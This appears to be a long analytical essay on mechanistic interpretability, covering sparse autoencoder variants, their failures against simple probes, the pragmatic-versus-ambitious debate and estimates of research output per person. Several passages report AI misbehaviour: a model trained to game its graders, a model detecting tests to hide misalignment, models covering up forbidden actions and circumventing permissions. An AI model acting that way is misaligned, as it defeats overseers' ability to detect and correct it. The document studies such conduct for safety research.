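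The work that led from the toy models to circuit tracing is probably the field's best example of complementarity, because each step would have been much harder without the one before. It is weaker evidence of increasing returns, because it involved only a few dozen people, many of them at Anthropic, and might have advanced almost as fast in a much smaller field.

Much of the other work modified the autoencoder. Gated autoencoders use separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strongly. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary from token to token while fixing the average. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small sets of features inside larger ones. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) makes a further change to the training.

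Ten such variants may be alternatives to the same original rather than successive improvements, and it is often hard to say which is best. BatchTopK rebuilds activations more accurately than TopK, for example, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the results of its comparison with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B as mixed. Later work did build on some variants. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, used JumpReLU in their transcoders. The survey classes 28 of its 138 studies as mainly about autoencoder design. The share of such studies fell from 5 of 18 in 2024 to 10 of 66 in 2026, which suggests that researchers were moving from designing autoencoders to using them, although the numbers are small and the studies weren't randomly selected.

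A standard method also makes papers quicker to produce. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that sparse coding, which covers autoencoders and transcoders, occupied 50 to 100 full-time equivalents, and lists 44 outputs from that year. It estimates 100 to 200 full-time equivalents for reverse engineering by other means and lists 33 outputs. These figures give 0.4 to 0.9 outputs per full-time equivalent in sparse coding, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in other reverse engineering. The lists are incomplete, and Arb spent only about two hours on each topic. Even if the gap is real, it may mean only that a researcher with a ready-made autoencoder can finish a modest paper sooner.

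Arb describes the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly". Because so many people used one method, an improvement in training could help all of them, but they also shared its weaknesses. Every user of Gemma Scope depended on the assumption that features are directions, and on one team's choice of how many should be active. By the time Anthropic published its circuit tracing in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods on a practical task.

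## 2023 to 2026: tests of usefulness and disagreement about aims

Google DeepMind's change of priorities followed more than a year and a half of argument about whether interpretability was useful for AI safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through Neel Nanda's list of ways the research might reduce risks from AI and rejected nearly all of them. He thought it better to work on each safety goal directly than to hope that one kind of research would serve them all. He doubted that interpretability could reveal deception or predict what future systems would do, since people mostly used it to explain behaviour they had already seen. He also worried that successful interpretability research would help companies build more powerful AI.

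Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is true of much basic science, but it doesn't help a funder choose between interpretability and other basic research. *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability* granted that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt, but pointed out that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures.

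### Enough people already?

Segerie also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. Later that year, a review of alignment research agendas suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now", though it praised the field as a way in for newcomers.

This claim is about the value of one more researcher, so it can be true even while average output is rising. Suppose 100 interpretability researchers each produce one result a year, and a 101st would add 1.2. The new researcher would raise the average slightly. But if they could produce two equally valuable results a year elsewhere in AI safety, interpretability already has enough people.

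Segerie mainly criticized the value of the results, which can't be judged by counting papers. By early 2025 several teams were testing whether the field's most popular method did anything that simpler methods couldn't.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if the method would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, it should already make something new possible. They tested it on recognising when a user wants a model's help with something harmful, even if the user adds a *jailbreak*, text meant to get round the model's safety training.

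Smith and colleagues compared a baseline linear probe, trained on the model's activations, with a sparse probe, which takes a weighted sum of only a few of the autoencoder's feature activations. They expected the sparse probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because limiting it to a few meaningful features would leave it less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

They made the unfamiliar prompts different in several ways:

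| | Training set | Unfamiliar test set |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including a role-play prompt | Two others |
| Ways of making a harmful-looking prompt harmless | Ask how many words it has; put it in a list and say to ignore it | Ask for it in capitals; ask for synonyms of its key words |

The linear probe, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, was nearly perfect both on prompts like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A sparse probe using about 20 features did well on the familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

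Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions. These did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoders were losing relevant information. Even a small reconstruction error can remove such information. In the worked example of an autoencoder above, x was (3, 4.2) and the reconstruction from one feature was (3, 4). Suppose the second number minus four-thirds of the first indicates harmful intent. This difference is 0.2 in the original and zero in the reconstruction, so the signal is lost.

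The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as brackets at the end, that a probe could have used as a shortcut. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues wrote that this experiment alone wouldn't have changed their plans. But other teams had found similar results on other tasks, and the few successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived problems. Smith's team gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority, kept the method as one tool among several, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

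### Stronger baselines and random networks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), one of those other teams, compared probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They included difficult conditions in which interpretable features seemed most likely to help, such as few examples, wrong labels or very unequal class sizes. Probes on autoencoder features performed best on some datasets. But with enough methods and 113 datasets, some methods will come out ahead by luck, so the team also compared whole toolkits. They could not consistently improve a set of simpler methods by adding autoencoders.

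In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results for autoencoders had repeatedly fooled them. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tested whether methods could detect a concept in a model's activations and *steer* the model, which means changing its activations so that it writes about that concept. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best detection methods used the difference between the model's average activations on text with the concept and on text without it.

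In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained transformers. A similar test in 2018 discredited some saliency maps. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features that reflect patterns in the text. Features from trained models may still describe what those models learned, but a good interpretability score isn't enough to show it.

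Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Autoencoders have done much better in other artificial tests under favourable settings, and nobody knows which of these tests real models resemble.

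### What defenders of the method replied

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the DeepMind experiment wasn't really a test of autoencoders. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a sparse probe that generalised better, because using fewer concepts doesn't necessarily help a classifier generalise. Marks also thought that a linear probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it finds. If so, the probe's success makes interpretability as a whole look less necessary.

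The DeepMind side replied that the size of the gap mattered. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find a concept people cared about.

Marks expected interpretability to be most useful when nobody has data that isolates the thing they want to detect or remove. In an earlier experiment, he and others trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Such a classifier can learn gender instead of profession, and nobody can tell from the training data which it has learned. A person could read descriptions of the autoencoder features the classifier used and switch off those related to gender, without examples of male nurses.

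Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintained that the argument held for harder cases. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. It is hard to say in general whether that is right, because examples of a model deliberately deceiving its developers may not be as easy to find as examples of male nurses.

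The best-known success for autoencoders came from an audit in March 2025. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in its training would score highly, even where the graders were wrong. Three teams discovered this with methods that included autoencoders, cleverly chosen prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to the model's internals or training data, so its failure doesn't show which kind of access mattered more. Marks, who led the study, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

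### Proxy tasks or full understanding

These results led some researchers to question the aim of mechanistic interpretability as well as its most popular method. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team would choose safety problems that interpretability researchers were well placed to solve, and judge its progress by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time in this way in 2025, mostly with simple tools such as probes and steering.

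The best argument for this approach is that researchers can otherwise work for years on a method without discovering that it doesn't help. Autoencoders, for example, became more accurate by the field's own measures while simpler methods kept beating them at practical tasks.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. As *Balancing Rigor and Utility* recounts, a team under Jack Lindsey measured a misalignment rate of zero, which seemed suspiciously good. The model could detect that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of being in a test, some misaligned behaviour appeared. They didn't need a full account of the model to learn something they had not learned from its behaviour alone.

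*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, likewise proposed judging the research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability. Their co-authors include Naomi Saphra, Sarah Wiegreffe and Marius Mosbach, who had earlier written about the divide between mechanistic interpretability and NLP, so the demand for usefulness came from both communities.

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse transformers, argued for full understanding in the same month. He compared it to debugging, where a programmer who prints only a few values has to guess at the problem and test each guess, while one who can see the program's whole state may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding would be especially valuable when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model that seems to behave well may only be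 pretending. Gao also argued that deeper knowledge was more likely to stay useful for future AI systems, which may be very different from today's.

Lee Sharkey's version of the case is that the failures so far belong to particular methods. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had themselves described many of the faults of autoencoders, and Smith and colleagues sent readers there for a fuller list. Sharkey has since worked on splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. If W stands for all the weights, the aim is to write

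W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

so that each part P is simple and only a few parts matter for any one input. The parts have to add up to the original weights, so the method is not supposed to leave anything out, as the autoencoders had done in the DeepMind test. The first demonstrations were on toy models.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that proxy tasks may select the wrong research. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if every project must also beat methods that need few resources and ignore the internals, the projects that do so will survive whether or not they produced any understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* is more sympathetic to the pragmatic approach, but objects that the approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal.

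Much of this disagreement depends on whether partial understanding is useful. Marks thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. That seems right for finding a fault, since one clear example is enough. Ruling out a fault is different, because a dangerous mechanism could be in whatever part of the model remains unexplained. Nanda doubts that interpretability will provide that assurance. Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026) quotes him as saying that it can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Gao and Sharkey are more hopeful, but nobody has come close to fully explaining a model that people use, so experience can't yet show who is right.

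### The laboratories in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to promote full reverse engineering, has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now works on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

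Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the models than with failures of earlier research. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

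These investigations have had mixed results. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time, and suspected this was due to changes in training. Its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Those audits also used other methods, so the whole process failed, not just interpretability.

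Anthropic also uses interpretability in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes on new models. One card concluded, for example, that a model had regarded getting round its permissions as a legitimate strategy. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how far such tools can be trusted. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary transcripts, such as a coding mistake, and measured how often it occurred before and after a change to the prompt. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given change would affect the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

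- a sparse autoencoder
- an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations
- a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic trains to turn activations into plain text

None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted faults. The result held for two target models and three families of predicting agents. A tool sometimes pointed to the right cause, but in other cases it missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Its output almost never stated that one thing had caused another. Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards usually concern more sophisticated behaviour, which the tools may be better at describing. They still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, and point out that most system cards omit what a reader could have learned from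 the transcript alone.

Some researchers have gone back to single neurons. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that using neurons to steer open models worked about as well as trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers don't have to train an autoencoder first.

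Ambitious work continues on a smaller scale. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, which the three pursued at Anthropic with a one-layer transformer. There is also commercial interest. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability company. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had led the study of curve detectors in 2020.

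### Output measured by usefulness

One way to measure a tool's usefulness is by its *uplift*, meaning how much better people or AI agents do a task with the tool than with the best alternative. By this measure, ten papers that each improve autoencoders provide no uplift if a linear probe still does better, even if each paper built on the one before. Complementarity between papers therefore doesn't guarantee useful output.

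Uplift also changes when the alternatives to a tool get better or worse. Suppose an auditor finds 60 of 100 faults with a tool and 50 without it, an uplift of 10. If the auditor finds 75 with an improved tool, but a better AI model also finds 75 by reading transcripts, the uplift falls to zero. If models then stop writing down their reasoning and the transcript reader finds only 40, the uplift rises to 35 without any new interpretability research. In Y = A·N^β, with Y measured by uplift, both changes in the alternative belong in A, because neither depends on the number of researchers.

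Negative results can also be useful, especially in a large field. Arb estimated that sparse coding had 50 to 100 full-time equivalents working on it. If a negative result led all of them to spend one month on something better, it would redirect about four to eight person-years of work. But this benefit is large only because so many people adopted the method before anyone tested it thoroughly against simple baselines.

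The linear probe, which did so well in these tests, was already common in NLP before 2020, so its invention was not a result of the growth of mechanistic interpretability. Counting autoencoder papers from 2024 and 2025 would therefore probably overstate the field's useful output in those years, unless their ideas eventually lead to a method that does beat the probe.

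## Did output per researcher rise?

Nobody has properly measured whether output per researcher rose as mechanistic interpretability grew, even by the crude measure of papers. The available figures suggest that papers per researcher stayed roughly level between 2021 and 2025. Allowing for quality makes the answer less certain and, if anything, less favourable. The counts that appear to show a very large rise divide the papers of a large group by the headcount of a much smaller one.

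### How many researchers there were

About 10 to 20 people worked on circuits in early 2021. A guess from late 2023 was that 80 full-time equivalents worked on ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's algorithms completely. They worked at Anthropic, Apollo, DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organisations. For 2025, Arb Research's ranges for reverse engineering and sparse coding add up to 150 to 300.

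These figures are very rough. The 2023 guess came with a question mark, and Arb said its figures were off by an unknown amount because it used only public information. The categories also changed across Arb's first three yearly reviews, ending with 2025's. The main heading went from "ambitious" interpretability to "good-enough" interpretability to reverse engineering, and sparse autoencoders gained their own heading.

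A wider definition changes the size of the field more than its growth. In 2023 it would add about 12 people at EleutherAI, 15 working on changing models' activations and 5 at the start-up Leap, for a total of 112. In 2025 it would add people working on four neighbouring topics, for a total of 200 to 450. Under either definition, the headcount grew roughly twofold to fourfold in two years. The wider total probably counts some people twice, since Arb lists the same paper under both sparse coding and the comparison of models before and after further training.

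Technical AI safety as a whole had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The later figure is a sum of guesses for some 70 organisations, based on their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. Inferring headcount partly from output makes organisations that publish more look larger, which pushes any calculated exponent towards 1.

The growth rate is uncertain too. A curve fitted to the later data rises by 21 per cent a year, which would mean about 340 people in 2022. But the curve is based on counting each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are included from 2010 onwards. Revisions have also tended to raise the figures for past years by adding people who had been missed. If people are still being missed at the same rate, the true figure for 2025 could be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200.

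### How many papers they wrote

The three machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A language model that read every title and abstract classified 2,328 of them as AI safety. The figures for complete years are:

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
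| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |

Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers over the whole period. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, which tries to stop small changes to an input from fooling a model. At least 442 of the interpretability papers, or two-thirds, date from 2024 or later, because the conferences had accepted only 215 AI safety papers of any kind by the end of 2023. If interpretability's share of safety papers was the same in the early years as overall, the proportion from 2024 or later is about nine-tenths.

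The boundary between AI safety and other research is unclear, especially for work on explaining AI to users, and a different classifier would have counted different papers. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, which made up most of what interpretability researchers wrote in 2022. Part of the later rise therefore came from people sending the same sort of work to conferences.

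### An exponent of nearly four

Between 2022 and 2025, headcount in AI safety doubled while conference papers rose from 48 to 744. Putting these figures into the formula gives

β = ln(744/48) / ln(600/300) = ln 15.5 / ln 2 ≈ 3.95

This would be an extraordinary degree of increasing returns. Papers per full-time equivalent would have risen from 0.16 to 1.24 a year, and a tenfold increase in headcount would multiply output by almost 9,000. The formula also implies that a field of 75 people would produce one paper every five years, but about 15 people working on circuits published nine articles in little more than a year.

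The calculation goes wrong because the headcount leaves out the people who wrote most of the papers. Of roughly 2,300 AI safety papers with full text available, only about 600 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The share with such a link fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. University researchers who took up the subject increased the paper count, Y, but were not included in the headcount, N.

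The same thing can happen to any safety topic that becomes popular. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives a rough count of preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. The number rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because the method went from a safety topic to standard practice. The increase doesn't mean that the people who worked on it in 2021 became 70 times as productive.

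A fairer calculation would count only papers by people in the headcount. The share of such papers isn't known for 2022 or 2025. Assuming it was still as high in 2022 as in 2019, and already as low in 2025 as in 2026, gives a deliberately low estimate of their growth, from about 27 papers in 2022 to 117 in 2025.

| Papers counted | Growth, 2022 to 2025 | β if headcount doubled |
|---|---|---|
| All AI safety papers | 15.5-fold | 3.95 |
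| All AI safety papers, as a share of accepted papers | 6.3-fold | 2.7 |
| Linked papers, low estimate | 4.4-fold | 2.1 |
| Linked papers, low estimate, as a share of accepted papers | 1.8-fold | 0.8 |

Measuring the field's papers as a share of all accepted papers corrects for anything that made machine learning papers easier to produce in general, much as the study of Brazilian cities subtracted the rise common to all of them. But it probably corrects too much, because the conferences also grew by attracting more researchers, which is unrelated to productivity. The low estimate for linked papers could therefore mean anything from slightly diminishing to strongly increasing returns.

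Even the "linked" category matches the headcount only loosely, because it includes academics who thank Open Philanthropy for a grant but don't work at any of the organisations counted. It also isn't obvious whose output a joint paper should count as. Researchers at Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but appeared on 107.

Errors in the headcount matter just as much. If the headcount grew by 21 per cent a year, the first exponent in the table becomes 4.8. If it was 1,200 in 2025 and the 2022 figure was right, the exponent becomes 2.0. Conference papers for AI safety as a whole can't be used to judge returns until somebody matches them to their authors.

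### A closer match for interpretability

The ideal data would be a list of everyone who worked on mechanistic interpretability each year and everything they wrote, but nobody seems to have compiled one. The best substitute is to compare the circuits project of 2020–21, in which about 15 people wrote nine articles, with 2025, when 150 to 300 full-time equivalents worked on reverse engineering and sparse coding.

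Counts of their output in 2025 differ. Arb lists 77 outputs for the two topics. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counted 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues. If interpretability made up its usual 28 per cent of the AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, those conferences had about 210 interpretability papers.

| Count for 2025 | Outputs | Outputs per full-time equivalent | β since 2020–21 |
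|---|---|---|---|
| Arb's lists | 77 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Mechanistic interpretability papers | 100 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| All interpretability papers | 210 | 0.70 to 1.40 | 1.1 to 1.4 |

The circuits project produced about 0.6 articles per person. Output per researcher fell on Arb's lists, rose on the widest count, and could have risen or fallen on the third. The widest count is the least reliable because it includes many authors who aren't in the headcount. Arb's lists match their headcount most closely, since one team estimated both the people and the outputs, but Arb called them only "some outputs", so the true figure per person is higher.

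The starting headcount is also uncertain. If it was between 10 and 20, the exponents in the table could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6.

Academic databases show a steeper rise. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 papers on mechanistic interpretability from 2022 in Web of Science and 23 from 2024. Assuming steady growth between the headcount estimates for 2021, 2023 and 2025, headcount probably tripled over those two years, which would make β about 1.9. This result is fragile because the paper counts are so small. One fewer paper from 2022 would raise β to 2.2, and one more would lower it to 1.6.

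Over the same two years, the number of papers on explainable artificial intelligence in the database rose from 934 to 1,963. Dividing by that growth lowers β for mechanistic interpretability to 1.2. Much of the remaining rise must reflect the field's move from forums to venues that the database covers. The database counts are good evidence that the work had become visible to academics, but not that anyone had become more productive.

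The number of papers per researcher most likely changed little, with β near 1. A modest rise or fall would fit the figures equally well.

### Exponents in other fields

Other sciences give some idea of what a believable exponent looks like. Bettencourt and colleagues related the number of new papers each year in six fields to the number of people publishing in the field for the first time:

| Field | Exponent | Rise in papers when new authors rise tenfold |
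|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, from the mid-1990s | 1.37 | 23-fold |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 21-fold |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 19-fold |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 13-fold |
| H5N1 bird flu | 0.87 | 7-fold |
| Prions | 0.78 | 6-fold |

An exponent of nearly four is far outside this range. The estimates for interpretability cover most of the range, so they don't show whether the field behaved more like quantum computing or prion research.

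These exponents aren't quite the same as β in the returns formula, because they are based on the number of new authors instead of everyone at work. The two agree if newcomers are always the same fraction of the field. But suppose a field gains ten researchers every year, and each writes one paper a year from then on. After ten years it has 100 researchers and produces 100 papers a year. Papers have risen tenfold while the number of new authors has stayed the same, so a plot of papers against new authors would be a vertical line, even though each researcher is as productive as at the start.

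Bettencourt and colleagues also thought that something other than size might explain their highest exponents, which were for nanotubes and quantum computing. Both fields had recently received intense funding and media attention. Quantum computing had an exponent of 1.00 before the mid-1990s, which rose after Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that showed what a quantum computer could do and experimenters first ran some of them. These advances opened up new work, which would have raised output per person even if nobody had joined the field.

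Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared large and small subfields of the same discipline instead of following one field through time. They used about 390,000 papers in physics, 706,000 in mathematics and 242,000 in economics. The number of papers scaled as the number of authors to the power of 1.04 in physics, 1.07 in mathematics and 1.01 in economics. When they dropped physics papers with more than ten authors, which mostly come from large experiments, the exponent for physics rose to 1.09. Even at 1.09, a subfield with ten times as many authors produces only 23 per cent more papers per author.

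This small advantage disappeared when they counted an author once for every paper instead of once overall. The exponents fell to between 0.88 and 0.98. People in larger subfields were named on more papers, but each paper had more authors. If every authorship represents a similar amount of work, each paper took slightly more work as subfields grew.

Citations rose faster than papers, with exponents of 1.09 to 1.16 relative to the number of authors. At an exponent of 1.15, authors in a subfield ten times as large receive 41 per cent more citations each. This does not necessarily mean that their work is better, because a larger subfield also has more people to cite it, and its papers list more references. Dong and colleagues found exponents of 1.04 to 1.12 for references, which accounts for much of the advantage in citations.

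Researchers in larger fields have more co-authors on average. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) reports that in nine fields, the number of co-authorship links grew as the number of authors raised to a power between 1.05 and 1.38. In sustainability science, where the exponent was 1.27, a tenfold increase in authors gave the average author nearly twice as many co-authors. If everyone worked with everyone else, as in the simplest model of complementarity, the exponent would be 2. The measured exponents are much closer to 1, so most possible pairs of researchers in a large field never write anything together.

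### Separating size from time

Bettencourt and Kaiser measured a field's progress by its number of authors instead of by the calendar. This made growth curves with very different shapes look alike, which suited their purpose. But in a field that only grows, this method also counts the effects of other changes, such as better computers and models, as effects of size.

The possible error for interpretability is large. Headcount grew by roughly 60 to 90 per cent a year between early 2021 and the end of 2025. If cheaper computing, free models and coding assistants together made research 20 per cent easier each year, they would have added 0.3 to 0.4 to the measured exponent. Subtracting that from the table's estimates for 2025, which run from 0.7 to 1.4, leaves about 0.4 to 1.0. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high given how much the software and models improved in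 those years.

Deciding what to subtract is also difficult. GPT-2 was outside help, since OpenAI would have released it whether or not anyone studied its circuits. But TransformerLens was built within the field and became more worth building as the field grew. Subtracting the benefit of all better tools would therefore remove some of the increasing returns as well.

Comparing topics within one year avoids the problem of time, because everyone has the same computers and models to choose from. Arb's estimates for 2025 allow a small comparison of this kind:

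| Topic | Full-time equivalents | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100 to 200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50 to 100 | 44 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10 to 50 | 11 |
| Extracting hidden knowledge | 20 to 40 | 9 |
| Comparing models before and after further training | 10 to 30 | 9 |
| Causal abstraction | 10 to 30 | 3 |

Fitting the power law to these six topics, using the middle of each range, gives a β of 1.05, close to the figures for subfields of physics and mathematics. But with only six points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.9. The first two rows alone would give −0.4, because sparse coding has half as many people as the other topic but more outputs. As with cities, differences between topics may have nothing to do with size, and ready-made autoencoders probably explain some of the difference between these two.

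A sudden change in headcount would be more informative, but mechanistic interpretability has so far grown without one. If a large funder withdrew and a third of the researchers left within a year, the tools and models would stay much the same, so the change in output per remaining researcher would show how much they had depended on the others. Even then, the comparison could mislead if the people who left were not typical.

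### Allowing for quality

In all the figures so far, ten minor variations on a method count for more than one discovery. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, which started with about 350 and grew by adding others that cited at least three of them. Its compiler, a newcomer to the field, judged that most of the papers weren't substantive and blamed academic incentives to publish.

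Weak papers affect the exponent only if their share of all papers changes. If half the papers are worthless every year, the number of good papers grows as fast as the total. But if, for example, 80 per cent of AI safety papers were substantive in 2022 and 30 per cent in 2025, the 15.5-fold rise in papers would be only a 5.8-fold rise in substantive ones, and the exponent would fall from nearly four to 2.5. Nobody has estimated how the share changed in interpretability.

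Rapid growth in a field inflates citation counts, which makes them an unreliable way to weigh papers by importance. Imagine a field that publishes 100 papers this year, each citing 20 earlier papers in the field. If the field has been doubling every year, there are only about 100 earlier papers to cite, so they receive an average of 20 citations each. If it has instead published 100 papers a year for ten years, there are 1,000 earlier papers, and they receive an average of two each, even if the papers are equally good. Interpretability grew fast enough that its early papers would have collected many citations even if they had been mediocre, so a rise in citations per researcher wouldn't show that the work had improved.

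Reuse is a closer measure of complementarity. Several results on sparse autoencoders led to new work by other people within nine months, while nobody followed up on the missing curve detectors for four years. Researchers seem to have begun building on each other's findings sooner, but recent results can only show short delays, because a 2025 finding that someone first uses in 2029 can't be on the list yet.

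A larger field would also shorten the delay before a result is reused, without making anyone more productive. If each researcher has a 1 per cent chance of picking up a given result in any month, the average wait for the first reuse is about seven months in a field of 15 and two weeks in a field of 200. Earlier reuse is a benefit, but each researcher still picks up others' work at the same rate. The examples of reuse therefore can't show that complementarity increased, only that it existed. A good measure would count how many results each new paper depended on and how much work they saved.

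Counting only milestones keeps the many small papers from inflating the measure of output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka chose 11 milestones from the history of mechanistic interpretability: 3 from 2020, 1 from 2021, 3 from 2022 and 4 from 2023. The average rose from 2 a year in 2020–2021 to 3.5 a year in 2022–2023. With 15 people in the field in the first period and 50 to 80 in the second, β is only 0.3 to 0.5.

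The list is too short and depends too much on personal judgment to support a firm conclusion. Three of its 11 milestones come from NLP work on causal mediation and causal abstraction, whose researchers aren't in the headcount. Removing those three raises β to between 0.7 and 0.9. The list also omits the induction heads study and both papers that made sparse autoencoders popular in 2023. Also adding these three gives a β of 0.9 to 1.2, so a few reasonable changes to the list turn steeply diminishing returns into constant or slightly increasing ones.

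Lists of milestones are biased against large fields. Someone drawing up a table for a review picks a few highlights from each year, whether the year produced 10 good papers or 100. The list also stops in 2023, before most of the growth in papers, perhaps because it takes time for people to agree on what was important.

The harshest adjustment is for usefulness. After sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler probes on practical tests, a sceptic might exclude Arb's 44 sparse-coding outputs but still count the people who produced them. That leaves 33 outputs from 150 to 300 full-time equivalents, and β since 2020–21 falls to between 0.4 and 0.6. This is surely too severe, since some of those papers exposed the problems and others may still lead to useful work. Applying the test only to 2025 is also unfair, because the work on curve detectors had no practical use either. Still, there is no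 sign that the average researcher was producing more useful results in 2025 than in 2021.

### When AI systems do part of the research

Headcount became a much worse measure of effort in 2026. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate covers the whole company, and the share in interpretability may be quite different.

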